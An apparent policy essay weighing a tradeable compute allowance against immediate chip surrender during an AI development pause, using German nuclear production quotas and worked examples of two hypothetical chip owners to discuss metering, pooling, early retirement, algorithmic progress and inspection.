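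An allowance measured in computing operations avoids this problem. Scher and colleagues already measure computing power in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single H100 chip, 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. A regulator could count H100-hours, so that an hour on one of Newco's chips would use three times as much allowance as an hour on one of Oldco's. Oldco's 122.6 million H100-hours would then run Newco's chips for only 40.9 million hours, and total work would stay the same. The German quotas avoided the problem from the start because they counted electricity rather than hours of operation.

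| | Oldco | Newco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Years left | 2 | 4 | |
| Compute-hours (million) | 122.6 | 245.3 | 367.9 |
| Speed compared with an H100 | 1 | 3 | |
| H100-hours (million) | 122.6 | 735.8 | 858.5 |
| Operations | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

The last row uses an assumption from the draft agreement, that chips work in faster 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed. That gives about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per H100-hour.

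The law would have to define a chip's speed carefully. The top speed that Bornstein and Bedi give for the H100 is less than a seventh of the figure in the draft agreement, apparently because they left out the parts of the chip designed for AI. An owner would want the high figure used to set its allowance and the low figure used to count its chips' running hours against that allowance.

### A meter that can be ready in time

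Germany could use calibrated electricity meters, which the industry had long relied on. Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably get around any monitoring built into current AI chips. For better technology, they rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, who expected that features able to withstand a capable state afraid of being caught would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might take only months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still expected two to five years. They hoped that adding the features to chips already being tracked would take one or two years.

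Fist, Khan and colleagues have since recommended, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that the American government now speed up the development of verification technology, so they evidently do not consider it ready. On this schedule Oldco would use up its allowance before anyone could install a secure meter.

A cruder form of metering could start sooner. Inspectors could count the chips at a site and deduct from the owner's allowance as if each chip ran at its rated speed for every hour it was switched on. The baseline would have to count hours in the same way. At 700 watts each, Oldco's 10,000 H100s would draw 7 megawatts at full load, so inspectors could use an electricity meter to check whether the owner's declarations were plausible. The allowance could not be measured in electricity, because if newer chips did more arithmetic per kilowatt-hour, moving the allowance to them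 would again raise total work.

Before MIRI's draft, Anthony Aguirre proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that hardware report how much computing it had done to the people responsible for it and to an international agency. The agency and its members would agree on legal limits. Aguirre wanted to limit the power of AI systems, but a regulator could use the same reports to deduct computing from an allowance.

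A count of operating hours does not show whether a chip was used for training or inference. The draft agreement therefore has owners declare what their chips are doing and lets inspectors rerun some of the work to check. Inspectors would also use cameras and measure heat and network traffic. The German quotas needed hardly any new staff, but an allowance for AI chips would need staff at every large site before any hours were counted. The government would still have to do all the work of finding and inspecting chips.

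### Many allowances in one training run

A reactor that received quota from another plant ran for longer at the same power, so it could never produce ten years' worth of electricity in a month. A single chip also has a maximum speed, but a company can connect thousands of chips, and it could buy allowances from many owners for one purpose.

Three companies like Oldco would each have too small an allowance to train a model with 10²⁷ operations, but together they would have 1.3 × 10²⁷. If they sold their entire allowances to a company with 100,000 of the faster chips, that company could finish the training run in 39 days. The total would stay within the limit, but the resulting model might still be the kind the government wanted to prevent.

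The draft agreement would let inspectors limit how many operations a chip performs per second. The limit would have to be very low, because a large data centre can finish a banned training run quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days. To stretch that to two years, the regulator would have to hold Oldco's chips to 0.16% of their speed, equivalent to 16 H100s at full speed, and the company could hardly serve any customers.

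Restricting the connections between chips would do more. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does. A data centre with slow connections could therefore answer customers' questions at full speed but couldn't train a large model efficiently. Scher and colleagues warn of complications. Researchers could also weaken the restriction by finding ways to train over slow connections, so the draft would restrict research on distributed training.

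How much a cap on pooling would help depends on how large a training run must be to be dangerous. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, are concerned with models well beyond today's best, and argue that training one significantly larger than OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If so, the regulator could prevent most of the harm by limiting how much allowance one company may collect. But if MIRI is right to draw the line at 10²⁴ FLOP, such a limit would help little, because Oldco's own allowance would cover more than 400 runs of that size. The government would then need a separate ban on training, and the allowance would apply only to the work that remained legal.

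### When chips retire early

An allowance limits an owner only if the owner would otherwise have used more. Suppose the standard life is five years but companies replace their chips after four. Oldco would have one year of use left and an allowance for two. Newco would have three years of use left and an allowance for four. Together they would hold 245 million unneeded H100-hours, more than a quarter of the total. If they could not transfer these hours, the limit would change nothing, because both companies would replace their chips before using up their allowances.

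If holders could transfer their allowances, the surplus would go to whoever still had working chips. This would resemble the sale of Stade's leftover quota, which helped keep Biblis A open, except that it could happen across the whole industry at once. The permits that the government had meant to limit AI computing would then extend its use.

Owners may not retire chips early during a phase-down. An H100 bought for $31,000 and used 70% of the time for five years costs about a dollar per hour of use. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it costs only 7 cents an hour, before cooling and staff. An owner that had already paid for the chip would keep using it as long as the work earned more than the running costs. Companies replace such chips mainly because they can put better ones in the same building with the same power supply. If nobody could buy new chips, the old ones would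 stay useful for longer, and the standard life would be too short rather than too long.

The regulator cannot know in advance which will happen, so the allowance also needs an end date. Germany added one nine years after issuing the quotas and had to compensate the owners for what they could no longer use. A government could avoid such a claim by announcing the allowance and the end date together and leaving enough time to use the allowance. With a four-year limit, Newco could use its own allowance and all of Oldco's by running its chips 82% of the time. If the limit were three years, it would have to run them 93% of the time just to use its own allowance, and even running them constantly, it could use less than half of Oldco's. Because buyers could use so few of its hours, Oldco would have to accept a low price or use the hours itself.

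### A growing return on each operation

Unlike a kilowatt-hour, which did the same work in 2010 as in 2000, an operation on an AI chip achieves more over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Single inventions can bring larger drops. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the requirement by a factor of about seven.

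At that rate, an operation in the fourth year would do as much for training as 27 in the first. The allowance would therefore become more valuable the longer Newco waited, whereas the German operators who held back production were mostly waiting for a different government. But Newco could not save everything for the end, because its chips have a top speed too. Its best plan would be to leave them off for about 14 months and then run them without a break. If progress came in yearly steps, this would get 37% more training out of the same allowance than steady use would. Most companies would probably not give up more than a year of income for this reason alone, but a company that also hoped for an extension might.

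The regulator could cancel the effect by shrinking unused allowances by two thirds every year. Newco would then receive the equivalent of about a year and a half of its former computing, spread over four years, and lose 63% of its original allowance. A cut of that size would defeat the purpose of using the allowance as compensation. It would also penalize companies that only ran finished models, whose work might not have become three times more efficient.

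Scher and colleagues deal with the problem by restricting research into better training methods. They call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing would otherwise fail within years, because even consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The same applies to an allowance, since a finite number of operations caps AI progress only if the methods stop improving. Enforcing a research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services would be far harder than reading a meter, and an allowance would not make it easier.

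### Which transfers to favour

Germany made it easy to transfer production quotas to newer reactors because it presumed they were safer. A regulator that copied this rule for AI chips would shift computing to the most capable hardware, where a company could finish a dangerous training run sooner. Transfers would go in the wrong direction even if the allowance were measured in operations, which would keep the total constant.

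A rule based on inspection would come closer to the purpose of the German rule. Owners could move allowance freely to facilities where inspectors could rule out prohibited work, but would need consent to move it the other way. A facility's size is a poor guide to whether inspectors could rule out such work. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, while those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. But the largest sites are also the best places to train a model, and under the draft, former frontier-training sites would be watched more closely. It would make more sense to favour sites with slow connections over those with fast ones, whatever their size.

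The regulator would also have to decide what happens to the chips of a company that sells its allowance. A closed reactor stays where it is, and nobody can restart it in secret. If Oldco sold all its hours, it would still have 10,000 working chips that it could hide, export or sell. Each transfer should therefore take effect only after inspectors certify that the seller's chips have been destroyed. The German law likewise waived the consent requirement for some transfers only if the donor reactor closed permanently. The draft agreement already treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

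Transfers between countries raise a separate difficulty. An American company that bought allowances in China would shift computing power between two governments that do not trust each other. Both would probably insist on a veto, which would split the market in two.

### What an allowance offers over surrender

Surrender costs the government money at the start. At the 2025 price, Oldco's 10,000 H100s would have cost about $310 million new. A government that paid for the remaining two fifths of their standard life would owe about $125 million, and Oldco could claim more for lost profits. With an allowance, Oldco would earn that money from its customers instead. The government might still owe some compensation, because American courts can also treat a severe limit on the use of property as a taking. But an owner allowed to run its chips for their full standard life would have a weaker claim.

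A finite allowance would let customers keep their services for a few years and give them time to adjust. This is an advantage over surrendering the chips, but not over MIRI's plan, under which customers could use existing models without a fixed limit.

An allowance scheme would also give owners a reason to declare their chips, because only a declared chip would come with a right that the owner could use or sell. Confiscation gives every owner a motive to hide chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The incentive to declare would be strongest for small companies with chips they no longer needed. It would not persuade a government with a secret AI project, and Scher and colleagues point out that China and the United States would each suspect the other of having one. Some owners might register broken chips to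 collect allowances, but those chips would receive little or nothing if the baseline were recorded use.

Companies would object that a phase-down helps foreign competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American laboratories could give up a large share of their computing and lose less ground than one might expect, because each step up in ability takes many times more computing than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, halving a company's computing sets it back by less than a third of a step. This answers some of the companies' fears, but it is a problem for the government, because a modest cut in total computing would hardly slow dangerous development.

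| | Immediate surrender | MIRI's draft agreement | Residual compute allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | The government, unless it destroys them | Owners, under inspection | Owners, under inspection, until destruction |
| What the chips may do | Nothing | Run existing models and do limited training | Approved work, up to a fixed total |
| When their use ends | At once | No fixed date | When the allowance runs out or on the end date |
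| Payment to owners | Compensation for the chips | Optional purchases and subsidies | Mainly income from continued use |

### What surrender offers over an allowance

The strongest reason for surrender is that a company could reach the banned level of computing before its allowance runs out. After two years Oldco would have stopped, and half the chips in the example would be gone. But three quarters of the computing power would remain, because Newco's chips are faster. Running all of them at once, Newco could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in a little over nine hours. The draft agreement suggests that inspectors should be able to reach a site within 12 hours of an international airport, so they would have to be there already to stop Newco in time.

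Surrender removes the greatest risk much sooner than an allowance does, even if it takes just as long to complete. MIRI estimates that governments would need 100 days to find all clusters above 100 H100s and two years to find the rest. But they could monitor the most dangerous sites, those with more than 10,000 H100s, from the first day. If a government can send inspectors to these sites that quickly, it can also have them switched off.

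Approved work may not be harmless either. Scher and colleagues wrote that running the AI systems of August 2025, as opposed to training them, did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that inspectors' work would become harder once running a system could have that effect. Fist and colleagues now describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. If finished models can do useful AI research, a company could use its inference allowance to develop better training methods. The regulator would have to check what the models were working on, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how difficult this would be.

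An allowance would also give the companies holding it an interest in a change of policy. Like the German operators that held back production before an election, they would have a political motive to save their allowance, in addition to the technical reason to wait. The regulator could remove much of this motive by issuing the allowance in instalments that lapsed after a few months. Owners would then lose their protection against long repairs and official delays, which was the main attraction of a production volume for the German utilities. Pausing the expiry period during an official shutdown would restore part of that protection.

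Surrendering chips is harder to reverse than an operating allowance. A new government could cancel the ban, but it could not return the chips if its predecessor had destroyed them. People who doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify either policy will see this as the best argument for an allowance. If the fears proved exaggerated after two years, Newco would still have its chips and half its allowance.

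Fist and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to both policies. They want any intervention to target only the AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. An allowance for all computing would do neither, because a customer's harmless question would use it up just as a dangerous experiment would. If slowing development became necessary, they would rather give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research.

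### Phasing out only the chips that can train

A proposal from October 2026 suggests a narrower use for an allowance. More than two dozen researchers, among them Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, want governments to stop production of chips that can train new models and allow only chips that run finished ones. Holliday told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that the pause might last about ten years. The new chips would gradually replace existing ones that can train models. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the three write that chips built for a single model already exist. Buyers have had little interest because new models soon make such chips outdated, but the three expect a pause to change that.

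An allowance could set the timetable for this replacement. It would apply only to chips that can train, so customers could move to the new chips as the allowances ran out. Because service could continue after the end date, the government could more easily refuse an extension. It would also have less reason to let companies move allowance to faster training chips, since anyone who needed more computing for inference could buy inference-only chips.

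The plan depends on how quickly manufacturers can supply the new chips. Oldco and Newco together use about 245 million H100-hours a year at the start. Inference-only chips would have to replace 61 million of those hours when Oldco stopped after two years, and the other 184 million after four years. If production fell behind, customers would lose services and the companies would ask for more time. If the new chips arrived early, the government could buy the remaining allowances and destroy the old chips. This would cost less than a buyout on the first day because fewer hours would be left.
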